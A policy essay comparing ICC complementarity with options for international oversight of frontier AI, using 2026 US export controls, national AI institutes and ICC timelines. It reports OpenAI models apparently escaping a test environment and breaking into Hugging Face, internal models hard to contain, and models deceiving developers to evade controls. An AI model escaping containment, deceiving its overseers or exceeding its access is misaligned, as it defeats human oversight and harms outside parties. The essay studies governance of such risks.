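The Brussels effect should work best for rules about training and testing. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, and a company usually offers the same model in every country, so a test it runs for European regulators also protects people in Brazil. A rule about how people may use a model spreads less easily, because the company can switch a feature off in Europe and leave it on elsewhere.

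A company can also withhold its models from a jurisdiction. In 2024 Meta kept its image-processing Llama models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. But it published the weights elsewhere, so anyone could copy the models, and Europeans were exposed to whatever risks they posed without being able to use them legally.

Scholefield and colleagues think countries would have a strong incentive to join an agreement if the United States and China, like the EU, kept non-compliant AI out of their markets. Without such an agreement, market access gives power mainly to places with many rich customers. Even the EU has to consider that Washington may treat an order against an American company as a hostile act, as Vance's warning implied. A company that keeps a dangerous model for its own research does not need access to any market.

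### What the United States did in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how fast a home state can act. Early that month Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The order did not create compulsory licensing, and according to an analysis at Just Security, the president could not lawfully have done so without a statute. Export control law gave the government another way to act on a model it was worried about.

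According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The government did not order a general shutdown, as the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

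The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*).

No existing international body could have done this. The Rome Statute gives a state a month just to tell the ICC that it is already investigating, and this whole episode was over in less than three weeks. The episode is also evidence against the assumption that a home state will always protect its leading companies. But conditions were favourable, because Anthropic ran the models under its own control instead of publishing the weights, and it obeyed at once.

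It is much harder to say whether the government was right. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the concern, and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company examined what it believed to be the technique and found that it exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders could not check its account against the government's because the letter did not include the government's reasons.

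The motive was also in doubt. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic after feuding with it for almost a year over limits on the military use of Claude. A clear rule and a published finding would have made this suspicion easier to dismiss. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

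The next case did not clarify the rule. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. On the same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the supposedly voluntary system a de facto compulsory approval regime. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

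An AI body working like the ICC would have had little to add. The United States was dealing with the right company and the right danger, and the ICC's test would not cover a ban that was excessive or vindictive. The body might have had a case after 30 June if it suspected that the government had lifted the controls without fixing the problem. To check, it would have needed the government's test results. A body that reviewed regulators continuously could have asked more, such as what standard Commerce had applied and whether it had applied the same one to OpenAI.

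The order also shows that a home state looks after its own safety first. The government restricted access by nationality, although an American criminal could misuse the model as easily as a foreign one. Customers in dozens of countries lost access overnight, and their governments had no say. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Anthropic's account does not mention the institute having any part in the decision. If the danger had fallen mainly on foreigners and had not threatened American security or networks, it is not clear that the government would have acted.

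### Where the four positions disagree

Supporters of complementarity, continuous review, direct powers or national enforcement alone could agree on what a good regulator does and still disagree about what to build. Much of their disagreement is about four questions on how governments behave. The table shows what each position has to assume.

| Question | Review on failure, as at the ICC | Continuous review | Direct powers | National enforcement alone |
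|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does outside review change what states do? | Yes, because states want to keep their cases | Yes, because states want to pass | It matters less, since inspectors deal with developers | No, or not enough to be worth the cost |
| Can anyone see a failure in time? | Yes, from outside and before serious harm | Partly, because reviews expose weak regulators early | Only if inspectors are on site | Yes, but mainly the home state |
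| Will powerful states be held to the rule? | Yes, or the leading developers escape it | Yes, through the loss of trade | Yes, and they must let rivals inspect them | Nobody needs to hold them to one |
| Will governments obey the international body? | Yes, when it takes up a case against their wishes | Mostly, since other members apply the penalties | Yes, every day and on their own territory | The question does not arise |

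If failures of national enforcement are hard to see from outside, the case for international review when it fails is weaker, and the case for direct powers is stronger. If governments tend to defy international bodies, the case for direct powers weakens most, because they require the most obedience. Someone who expects both problems may favour national enforcement alone, simply because it requires the least from international institutions.

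However, national enforcement also depends on the demanding assumption that the few governments hosting the leading developers will restrain them even when the danger falls mostly on people elsewhere. The events of June 2026 support that assumption only for dangers that a government sees as threats to itself.

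## Does outside review make national authorities more capable?

Supporters of complementarity expect governments to do more enforcement themselves when an international body might otherwise take over. A government can use the police and judges it already has, which takes little more than a decision, or build the courts and skills it lacks, which takes money and years. An AI body would need many governments to build new capacity, because few of them can test a frontier model today.

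*A catalyst for justice?* (De Vos 2016) describes how the states that negotiated the Rome Statute wrote complementarity mainly as a limit on the Court, and how human rights organisations, donors and academics then recast it as a way of prompting states to act. Many of these advocates had originally wanted the ICC to have primacy over national courts. Some later took senior posts at the Court, and Moreno Ocampo made the idea official policy. The ICC has pursued it for about twenty years, long enough to see some results.

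### The statistical studies

Dancy and Montal (2017), in *Unintended Positive Complementarity*, studied how often African countries prosecuted their own soldiers, police and officials for human rights violations. They found more of these prosecutions in countries where the ICC had opened an investigation. Their models accounted for civil war and the general level of repression, and they report that the results changed very little when they extended the sample to the whole world. An earlier version of the paper, covering 46 African states from 1999 to 2011, also found more guilty verdicts in those countries.

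They argue that a government under investigation wants to look willing to prosecute, and that local lawyers and activists use this to bring cases. In Uganda, for example, a legal aid organisation reported more cases after the ICC investigation began. But most of the trials were not about the crimes the ICC was investigating. A policeman might be tried for torturing a prisoner while the generals stayed in their posts. This is why the paper's title calls the effect unintended.

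This result is tentative because the ICC had investigated only a handful of African countries, and it does not choose them at random. The trial data also rely heavily on the US State Department's annual human rights reports, whose staff may notice more trials in countries already under international scrutiny. Still, the finding is plausible, and it is the most direct statistical evidence that outside review leads states to prosecute more.

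Deterrence is a separate matter, since a government may kill fewer civilians without its courts improving. In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, Jo and Simmons (2016) studied 264 rebel groups and 101 states that had experienced civil war since 1945, covering the years 1989 to 2011. They counted intentional killings of civilians by government forces and rebels, using a dataset built from media reports. Other things being equal, governments that had joined the ICC killed about 47% fewer civilians than those that had not. One more ICC action a year, such as a new investigation or warrant, was associated with a 43% reduction.

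Jo and Simmons also scored each country's criminal law on a four-point scale, from having no law on international crimes to having reformed it substantially. Each step up was associated with 39% fewer killings. Countries that had joined the ICC were more likely to make such reforms, and membership predicted them far better than democracy or the rule of law did. This score is the study's closest measure of capacity, but it covers the content of the laws, not how well a country applies them. The link between legal reform and killings also narrowly missed statistical significance once Jo and Simmons controlled for a country's earlier trials, truth commissions and peace efforts.

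The main difficulty is telling whether joining the ICC made governments less violent, because those already becoming less violent may have been more inclined to join. Jo and Simmons compared members with similar non-members to address this, but they acknowledge that matching cannot remove unmeasured differences. Their count of ICC actions is also the same for every country in a given year, so another worldwide change over the same period could produce a similar pattern.

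In a correction to their article, Jo and Simmons (2017) reported that the rebel data contained duplicate entries, and the corrected results for rebels are weaker. The new coefficients imply that one more ICC action a year is associated with about 11% fewer killings by rebels, rather than 17%, and that rebels kill about 70% more civilians in states that have joined the Court. The findings on governments did not change.

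*International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* (Just Security, 2025), a political scientist's review of the research, cites a 2023 study which found that the Court deters rebels better than governments, the reverse of what Jo and Simmons concluded. Another 2023 study found no effect on sexual violence. The reviewer's own research suggests that ICC involvement can prolong a civil war when leaders expect no punishment at home, because they can no longer trade peace for an amnesty.

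In *Threats and Commitments*, a more recent study, Bates (2025) examined the 832 agreements that parties to civil conflicts negotiated between 2002 and 2019, nearly 30% of them in countries where the ICC was involved. According to Political Science Now's *Forcing War Criminals to Face Justice at Home*, Bates compared countries with no ICC involvement, countries under examination or investigation, and countries where the Court had issued warrants or gone further. Agreements were more likely to promise domestic trials if the ICC was involved. Bates also counted a refusal to grant amnesty for the worst crimes as a promise, which makes the measure generous. In Colombia and Sudan, which Bates studied in detail, leaders varied in how willing they were to keep their promises, but some who had made them only for show later found them hard to escape.

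Together, these studies find that governments under ICC scrutiny make more promises, pass more laws and hold more trials. None of them measures whether prosecutors became better at the job. An AI regulator that wanted to look willing to enforce the rules could similarly open more cases and fine more small companies without learning how to test a frontier model.

### Uganda and Sudan

Sarah Nouwen, a legal scholar, was much less impressed after doing fieldwork in Uganda and Sudan for *Complementarity in the Line of Fire* (2013). Both countries had changed their laws and set up new courts after the ICC became involved, but they had held hardly any trials for the crimes that had brought the Court there.

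Sudan created a special court for Darfur in June 2005, the day after the ICC Prosecutor opened his investigation. The special court mostly tried ordinary crimes such as robbery, and it tried nobody senior. Uganda's government had asked the ICC to deal with the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, and was content to leave the case to the court. It agreed to set up a special division of its High Court only during peace talks, when the rebels wanted an alternative to the ICC.

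Nouwen's explanation, quoted by Dancy and Montal, is that neither the ICC nor complementarity reduces "the often insuperable loyalty costs that domestic proceedings would incur". A president who puts generals on trial may lose the army's support, which presidents often fear more than an ICC warrant.

The Ugandan division eventually convicted Thomas Kwoyelo, a rebel commander, and sentenced him to 40 years in prison in October 2024, 15 years after the army captured him. The government did not lose any supporters' loyalty by convicting him, because he had fought against it.

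Nouwen and Dancy and Montal can both be right, because they counted different trials. Nouwen looked at whether states tried the people responsible for mass atrocities, while Dancy and Montal counted any trial of a state agent for a human rights violation. If both are right, that would be bad news for an AI body. A government loses the most loyalty when it prosecutes the people it depends on, and a government that depends on its leading AI company for growth, tax revenue or military technology has a similar reason to go after everyone else first.

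Outside review can also make a national institution more protective of its government. *The Unintended Negative Effect of Positive Complementarity* (2020) argues that complementarity made Israel's Supreme Court more deferential in cases about how the army fights. A national AI institute might likewise tone down a critical report if it thought an international body would use the report as evidence against its government.

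### Colombia

Colombia is probably the best example of outside review working. It joined the ICC in 2002, during a war between the army, left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries, and the Prosecutor began a preliminary examination in 2004. At the time, soldiers were murdering civilians and presenting the bodies as guerrillas killed in combat to improve their results. Colombian investigators later counted 6,402 victims between 2002 and 2008.

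In 2012 the government of President Juan Manuel Santos began peace talks with the largest guerrilla group, the FARC. It also changed the constitution so that the authorities could focus on some cases and suspend other cases and some sentences. The ICC Prosecutor's office responded with a long public report on Colombia's own proceedings. The office warned, as quoted by Bates, that it "would view with concern any measures that appear designed to shield" people from responsibility. The following year the Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, wrote to Colombia's Constitutional Court that suspending the sentences of those most responsible would not be acceptable. The court upheld the constitutional change but ruled out fully suspended sentences for those most responsible.

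Colombia's 2016 peace agreement created a Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a temporary court for crimes both sides committed in the war. Those who confess fully and early spend five to eight years under restrictions, doing work that benefits victims, instead of going to prison. Those who confess late can get five to eight years in prison, and those who deny everything and lose at trial can get up to 20. The court opened in 2018. A year later President Iván Duque, who had campaigned against the agreement, tried to change the law governing the court, but Congress and the Constitutional Court stopped him.

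In October 2021 the new ICC Prosecutor, Karim Khan, closed the examination after 17 years. He signed an agreement in which Colombia promised to keep funding the special court and protect its independence, and he kept the right to reopen the examination if circumstances changed. The special court delivered its first sentences in September 2025. It sentenced seven former FARC leaders to eight years of restrictions for a policy of kidnapping, and it sentenced twelve former soldiers for the killings of 135 civilians.

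The ICC deserves some of the credit. According to Bates, Santos's officials had begun planning how to satisfy the Prosecutor by 2010, before the talks were public. But Colombia already had independent judges, experienced prosecutors and determined victims' organisations, and it paid for most of the special court itself. The ICC influenced how Colombia used this capacity but did not have to create it. Even so, the special court's first sentence came 21 years after the examination opened.

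### Guinea

Guinea started with much less. On 28 September 2009, soldiers and police attacked an opposition rally in a stadium in the capital, Conakry. They killed more than 150 people and raped over a hundred women. Captain Moussa Dadis Camara, the head of the military government, had taken power in a coup the previous December. The ICC made its preliminary examination public within weeks, and in early 2010 Guinea appointed a panel of judges to investigate.

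The panel had little equipment, and several of the suspects kept their government posts. A United Nations team lent it an adviser, and the ICC Prosecutor's staff visited repeatedly to ask about progress. The judges finished only at the end of 2017, and successive governments then put off the trial. It opened on 28 September 2022, exactly 13 years after the massacre and a year after Colonel Mamady Doumbouya took power in another coup. Khan came to Conakry for the opening and closed the examination the same day.

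The trial went better than many people expected. State television broadcast it, victims testified, and it continued after an armed raid briefly freed Camara from prison in November 2023. In July 2024 the court convicted him and others of crimes against humanity and sentenced him to 20 years. In March 2025, while appeals were pending, Doumbouya pardoned Camara on health grounds.

Guinea became able to try a former ruler but still pardoned him after eight months. The Rome Statute has no rule on pardons, and the ban on trying someone twice would probably make it hard for the ICC to take the case now, since the trial appears to have been genuine. An AI body would have the same problem if it closed its file after a regulator ordered a company to withdraw a dangerous model, and a minister reversed the order months later.

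Human Rights Watch's *Two Tracks, One Destination* (2024) draws on research into preliminary examinations in Colombia, Guinea, Georgia and the United Kingdom. The Prosecutor's influence seemed to depend on how worried the authorities were about an ICC investigation and how actively the office used that worry. This pattern fits Colombia well. It also raises a doubt about closing examinations early, since Khan gave up much of his influence by closing them four years before Colombia's first sentences and nearly two years before Guinea's verdict.

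### Who pays for building capacity

The Court has offered national authorities more help over time. *Regional complementarity in international criminal law* (Bakare, 2024) quotes the Prosecutor's office's strategy for 2009 to 2012, which promised to encourage national trials "without involving the Office directly in capacity building or financial or technical assistance". The office would share evidence, invite local lawyers to take part in its work and urge donors to pay for the rest.

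In April 2024 Khan published a new policy that goes further. The office now offers national authorities technical help, advice on legislation and staff on the ground, and promises to still take cases that states neglect. According to the *Report of the Bureau on complementarity* (2024) from the Assembly of States Parties, the body of governments that oversees the Court, 13 national authorities and two other partners asked the office for help or used its information in about a year. The office sent 519 requests for assistance and notifications, and received 36 requests for cooperation.

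The governments have not provided much money for this. The Assembly has a platform where states can request legal help, but its secretariat has to run it within its existing budget. By late October 2024, three states had made official requests that year and received online meetings, with more to follow in 2025. Court staff can take part in training sessions only if this costs the Court nothing. The Prosecutor's office also has a trust fund for complementarity. Most of the money for courthouses, forensic laboratories and witness protection comes from aid agencies, the United Nations and the countries themselves.

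The Court could hardly pay to make national authorities more capable. Its 2025 budget was about €195 million, and its staff of just over 900 have to investigate in a dozen or so countries, run trials, protect witnesses and assist victims. By the end of 2025 it had convicted nine people of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, not counting verdicts overturned on appeal, and three of those nine convictions came in the second half of that year. The Court also sometimes lacks technical skills. According to the Assembly of States Parties, when one national authority wanted data extracted from phones, the Prosecutor's office could not do some of the work and had to find another partner.

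National authorities do not always lack money. In *Positive Complementarity*, the International Law Association's committee deliberately studied the obstacles to national trials before considering whether outside help could overcome them. In its comments on the draft of Khan's policy, Human Rights Watch urged his office to work on governments' political will as well as their technical skills. Training judges in Guinea, for example, could not have prevented the pardon.

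### What national AI authorities can do

The three best-known authorities have very different combinations of staff, money, legal power over developers and access to models.

| Authority | Money and people | Legal power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | None of its own in 2025 | By agreement with developers |
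| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $15 million a year, according to Sexton's August 2026 memo | None of its own, though its parent department controls exports | By agreement with developers |
| EU AI Office | About 40 people in its AI safety unit | Can demand documents, evaluate models, order withdrawals and impose fines | By right, since August 2026 |

The British institute has the most experience. It has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 frontier systems. But it has depended on companies to give it access, which they had promised to do but were not legally required to.

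The American testing center is part of the Commerce Department, which showed in June 2026 that it has real power over developers, but the center itself is tiny.

In the EU, the office with the strongest powers lacks staff and money, which has hampered enforcement, and is still acquiring the technical knowledge it needs, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The law also has gaps, as the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. It was therefore not clear that the office could act in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

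China, the other main home of frontier developers, has plenty of legal power to regulate them. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public. Those checks focus much more on a service's output, including political content, than on whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The authorities with the skills tend not to be the ones with the legal powers. An international body could help the EU by lending it experts, but that would do much less for the United Kingdom, which mainly lacks a law that only the British Parliament can pass.

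Other countries usually have less in place. The international network of AI safety institutes started in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU. The broadest recent comparison is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which covers 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. It was published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers at Chinese institutes wrote the report, and the project's three leaders include a Cambridge academic. They scored each country on 22 indicators using public information. The table shows the share of countries with what they call relatively stable arrangements.

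| Capacity | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification and continuing checks on compliance | More than 40% |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling how developers deploy models | About a fifth |

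At most nine of the 24 countries have an established way of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and about five can reliably control its deployment. The 13 high-income countries scored well above the rest. As with money laundering, countries find it easier to write rules than to check whether anyone follows them.

These figures probably overstate what governments can do. They describe readiness, meaning the laws, institutions and procedures a country has announced, and not how many inspectors it employs or whether it has ever stopped a release. A secretive government, though, may be able to do more than it publishes. The researchers also warn against reading the scores as a ranking, and the 24 countries are not a random sample. Most of the roughly 170 countries they left out are poorer, and probably few of them could test a frontier model.

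### Would inability be the normal condition?

Few of these countries would count as unable under the ICC's narrow definition. If "unable" meant that a state could not competently test a frontier model, the great majority of governments would count as unable, and an international body could step in almost anywhere.

Most countries have no frontier developer to police, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The body would mainly focus on the United States, China and a few others, such as France. But developers and data centres can move. If a company trained its next model in a country with cheap electricity and no AI authority, that country would immediately become a home state, and the body would have to do the testing there from the beginning.

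The United States is the harder case. It has more AI expertise than any other country, and $15 million is a trivial sum for its government, so its weakness at testing is largely a choice. The drafters of the Rome Statute thought of inability as a misfortune, such as the collapse of a country's courts in a civil war. When a rich state underfunds its regulator, inability starts to look like unwillingness. An AI body should follow the *Katanga* judgment and ask only whether anyone had properly tested the model.

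The ICC's record suggests that outside review would be more useful in a country like the United States than in one that starts from nothing. Colombia had the judges and the money, and the Prosecutor's attention influenced how it used them. The American government could likewise increase its center's budget tenfold if it feared an embarrassing intervention. Guinea needed 13 years, foreign advisers and constant prodding to hold one trial, and a regulator for AI models would be needed much sooner than that.

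### Could an international body hire the skills that states lack?

Alternatively, the international body could do the testing itself in countries that cannot. This would be cheap compared with building a criminal justice system in a poor country. A hypothetical staff of 100 testers, each costing $500,000 a year including overheads, would cost $50 million a year, less than a quarter of the ICC's budget. Computing power for the tests would cost extra.

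Finding the people would be harder. AI companies can pay their best researchers several times what a government offers. Some have taken the pay cut to join the British institute, partly because the work matters and partly because it gives them access to models that few outsiders see. A well-run international body could probably offer the same. But it would be recruiting from the same small group as the national institutes, so it might weaken the authorities it was supposed to rely on. If it took 30 people from the EU's safety unit, about ten would be left.

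National authorities could borrow experts. Justice Rapid Response, an organisation that supports war crimes investigations, keeps a roster of specialists and sends them to national authorities that ask for help, usually to work alongside local staff. An AI body could keep a similar list of testers from national institutes, universities and private evaluation companies, and send a few to a country for the weeks before a release. Local staff would learn by working with them. However, many of these experts would have conflicts of interest, because they would come from countries whose companies compete with the one under examination, or would have worked for those competitors.

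Some of an AI body's help would be easier to provide than anything the ICC can offer. A courthouse serves one country, but a body that had written a good set of safety tests could give copies to every member at almost no cost. The World Internet Conference recommends sharing evaluation tools in this way. The most important tests would be the hardest to share. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information, and a company that obtained the questions could train its model to pass. The body would have to limit such tests to authorities it trusted to keep them secret, which might exclude the countries with the least capacity.

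## Can a national failure be seen before harm is done?

A body that steps in only after a national authority has failed must notice the failure, prove it and act on it. For AI, it must do all three before a model causes harm. The ICC has seldom had much trouble noticing failures. Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, repeatedly threatened in public to kill drug dealers, and the Philippine police themselves have reported more than 6,000 deaths in his "war on drugs". Even so, the Court did not have him in custody until March 2025.

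### The Philippine case from start to trial

The Philippines joined the Court in November 2011. The charges against Duterte cover his time as vice mayor of Davao City from that month, his later time as mayor, and part of his presidency.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | The Prosecutor announces a preliminary examination, and a month later the Philippines gives notice that it is leaving the Court |
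| March 2019 | The withdrawal takes effect |
| 24 May 2021 | The Prosecutor asks judges for permission to investigate |
| 15 September 2021 | The judges agree |
| 10 November 2021 | The Philippines asks the Prosecutor to defer to its own investigations |
| 24 June 2022 | The Prosecutor asks the judges for permission to resume |
| 26 January 2023 | The judges agree |
| 18 July 2023 | The appeals judges uphold that decision |
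| 7 March 2025 | The judges issue a warrant, and Duterte is in The Hague five days later |
| 23 April 2026 | The judges confirm the charges |
| 30 November 2026 | The trial opens |

Duterte's trial opened on the scheduled day (Reuters, *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte goes on trial at ICC*, 2026). It covers 84 murders and two attempted murders, which prosecutors describe as a sample, and they plan to call 70 to 100 witnesses (ABC News, *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court*, 2026). The three most recent ICC trials to reach a verdict took between three and a half and four and a half years.

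The part of the Philippine case most relevant to an AI body is the dispute over whether the country was already dealing with the crimes. The Prosecutor suspended his investigation on 18 November 2021, eight days after the government asked him to, according to the Philippine human rights group Karapatan. He could not resume it for 14 months. His office spent half of that time collecting and reading the government's documents, and the judges spent the other half considering the matter.

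The government's case was weak. In December 2021, Human Rights Watch's *Philippines ICC should continue drug war investigation* (2021) called the request "a transparent delaying tactic" and noted that the government had not brought a single indictment. The ICC's *Authorisation pursuant to article 18(2) of the Statute to resume the investigation* (2023) summarises the Prosecutor's objections to the government's documents. Many concerned administrative proceedings, which cannot lead to a criminal conviction. He found nothing on the killings in Davao between 2011 and 2016, and the criminal cases were overwhelmingly against low-level suspects. The judges were not satisfied that the Philippines was investigating the relevant crimes, so they did not have to ask whether it was willing or able to do so. The appeals judges agreed with this approach, according to the ICC's *Situation in the Republic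 of the Philippines* (2023).

The judges used the short route from the *Katanga* judgment, and it still took 14 months. The government needed only a letter, not good evidence, to stop the investigation for that long, because the burden of proof mattered only once the judges ruled.

Delay also gave the government time to withdraw from the Court. Two of the five appeals judges thought the Court had lost jurisdiction over the Philippines, because the withdrawal took effect before the Prosecutor asked to investigate. If one more judge had agreed, the case would have ended because the preliminary examination took more than three years.

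### How long the Court usually takes

The Philippine examination lasted 39 months, less than the 50-month average given in the ICC's *IER Final Report*, a 2020 review of the Court by independent experts. Before an examination begins, the Prosecutor's office may spend up to a year deciding whether to open it.

The office may not investigate in the country during this period, and some evidence does not last that long. The experts pointed out that companies often delete phone, bank and internet records within a few years. An AI company may delete its records of what a model did much sooner, unless a rule requires it to keep them.

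The experts blamed complementarity for much of the delay. The Prosecutor's office sometimes waited years for a government to show that it was willing and able to act. International Justice Monitor's *IER Blog Series* explains that the office could get stuck when national proceedings were good enough that judges might refuse an investigation, but too weak to justify closing the file. A slow national inquiry into an AI company would put an international body in the same position.

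The Court moves faster when a government or the Security Council asks it to act. Investigations began about one month after referral for Uganda, two months for Congo and three for Darfur, according to Gumpert and Nuzban's *Length of Proceedings at the International Criminal Court* (2021). But the Central African Republic waited 29 months after its first referral.

Disputes over admissibility add to this. The table gives approximate lengths for seven of them, from the first objection to the last ruling.

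| Dispute | Objection | First ruling | Final ruling | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | March 2011 | May 2011 | August 2011 | 5 months |
| Germain Katanga | February 2009 | June 2009 | September 2009 | 7 months |
| Abdullah al-Senussi | April 2013 | October 2013 | July 2014 | 16 months |
| Simone Gbagbo, former first lady of Côte d'Ivoire | October 2013 | December 2014 | May 2015 | 20 months |
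| Philippines | November 2021 | January 2023 | July 2023 | 20 months |
| Venezuela | April 2022 | June 2023 | March 2024 | 22 months |
| Saif al-Islam Gaddafi | May 2012 | May 2013 | May 2014 | 25 months |

The judges were quickest with Kenya, and that was the case in which Judge Usacka accused the lower chamber of sacrificing fairness to speed.

An AI body would probably be faster than these figures suggest. Many of the reasons Gumpert and Nuzban give for the Court's pace are peculiar to criminal trials over wars. The crimes are old and far away, witnesses need protection, and documents need translating. More than 4,000 victims took part in the trial of one Ugandan rebel commander. Much of the time is also spent waiting. The trial of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba lasted almost four years, but the judges sat on only 330 days, about a third of the working days available. A dispute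 over one company's tests would involve fewer people and a much smaller file, and nobody would be in prison waiting for the result.

### How fast the models change

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network without human help in every run that finished. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken into it. The median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

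The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave them extra access at the start. A real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack. Still, the models went from the easiest of these networks to the hardest in less than eight months, and only two of the seven ICC disputes ended that quickly. If an international body had opened a case in April about a model's hacking abilities, it would probably still have been arguing about admissibility when much more capable models went on sale.

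The British results also support relying on national authorities. The institute found the danger by testing, without waiting for an attack. It could do so because it had skilled staff and the developers gave it access. A foreign government or an international body has neither advantage unless a treaty provides it, and would learn about a regulator's failure mainly from what others chose to publish.

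### What nobody outside the company sees

A company can use a model for its own research long before the public hears of it, or without ever releasing it. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

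Outsiders cannot check how dangerous these models are, and worried employees may be more likely than others to talk to reporters. But the report makes it hard to defend a rule that applies only once a model is released. Such a rule would miss the models that most worry the companies' own staff, and might encourage companies to keep those models internal.

Current law requires companies to report some of this. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. Developers of such models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. But the Act covers models on the European market, so it probably doesn't apply to a model that an American company uses only in its American offices.

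California's law on frontier models, SB 53, comes closer. As passed in 2025, it gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But three of the four kinds of incident it lists involve harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their own assessments of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, but the law gives the office no power to test the models.

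Neither law requires anyone to tell an international body, and neither counts a skipped test as an incident. Incident reports would therefore not reveal the failure in this report's opening example until something went wrong. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there was at least a victim outside the company. If a model escaped its test environment but stayed within the developer's own network, only the developer's staff would know.

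### One untested model, day by day

Suppose a treaty covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody, including the developer, may use such a model until the developer's home state has seen the results of an agreed set of tests. On day 0, a developer starts using a new model for its own research without testing it. The regulator hears about it on day 5 and opens an inquiry, but only asks for some documents and sets no deadline. On day 10, a whistleblower tells another member government, which immediately refers the matter to the international body.

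Under the ICC's rules, and with the body working about as fast as the Court ever has, the case might go like this.

| Day | What happens | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Another member refers the matter | Assumption |
| 40 | The body opens an investigation and notifies its members | One month, as with Uganda's referral |
| 70 | The home state asks the body to defer to its inquiry, and the body immediately asks its judges for permission to go on | One month to reply under Article 18 |
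| 286 | The judges agree | Seven months, as in the Philippine dispute |
| 346 | The body names the developer, and the home state objects again, pointing to new steps in its inquiry | Assumes 60 days of investigation |
| 406 | The judges reject the objection, and the body can order a pause | Two months, as with Kenya |

The home state would need significant new facts to object a second time, but after nine months even a slow inquiry would have produced some. An appeal would take more time, though it would not necessarily delay the order. The body in this example also acted quickly. If it had first given the home state six months, after which the ICC Prosecutor may normally review a deferral, the order would have come on day 586.

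By day 406 the developer would have been using the model for more than 13 months, and might well have used it to train a successor. During the disputes, the body could at most have preserved evidence.

A treaty could shorten this by changing four rules:

- Developers must register every model above the threshold before using it.
- A home state that cannot produce the test results within 48 hours counts as having failed, until it shows otherwise.
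- A duty judge may order a pause before anyone has argued about admissibility.
- An objection does not suspend the order.

| Day | What happens under the faster rules |
|---|---|
| 10 | The body hears from the whistleblower and asks the home state for the results |
| 12 | No results have arrived, so the duty judge orders the developer to stop using the model and to keep its weights and logs |
| 19 | The judge hears the home state and the developer, and confirms or lifts the order |
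| 22 | Testers start work, from the home state if it has them and otherwise from the body |
| 43 | The tests end |
| 50 | The judges return the case to the home state or keep the pause in place |

The order now comes on day 12. These intervals are invented, but an international court has moved faster. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, to stop the United States from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen on death row in Arizona. The next day the judges ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed LaGrand that day.

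### What no deadline can shorten

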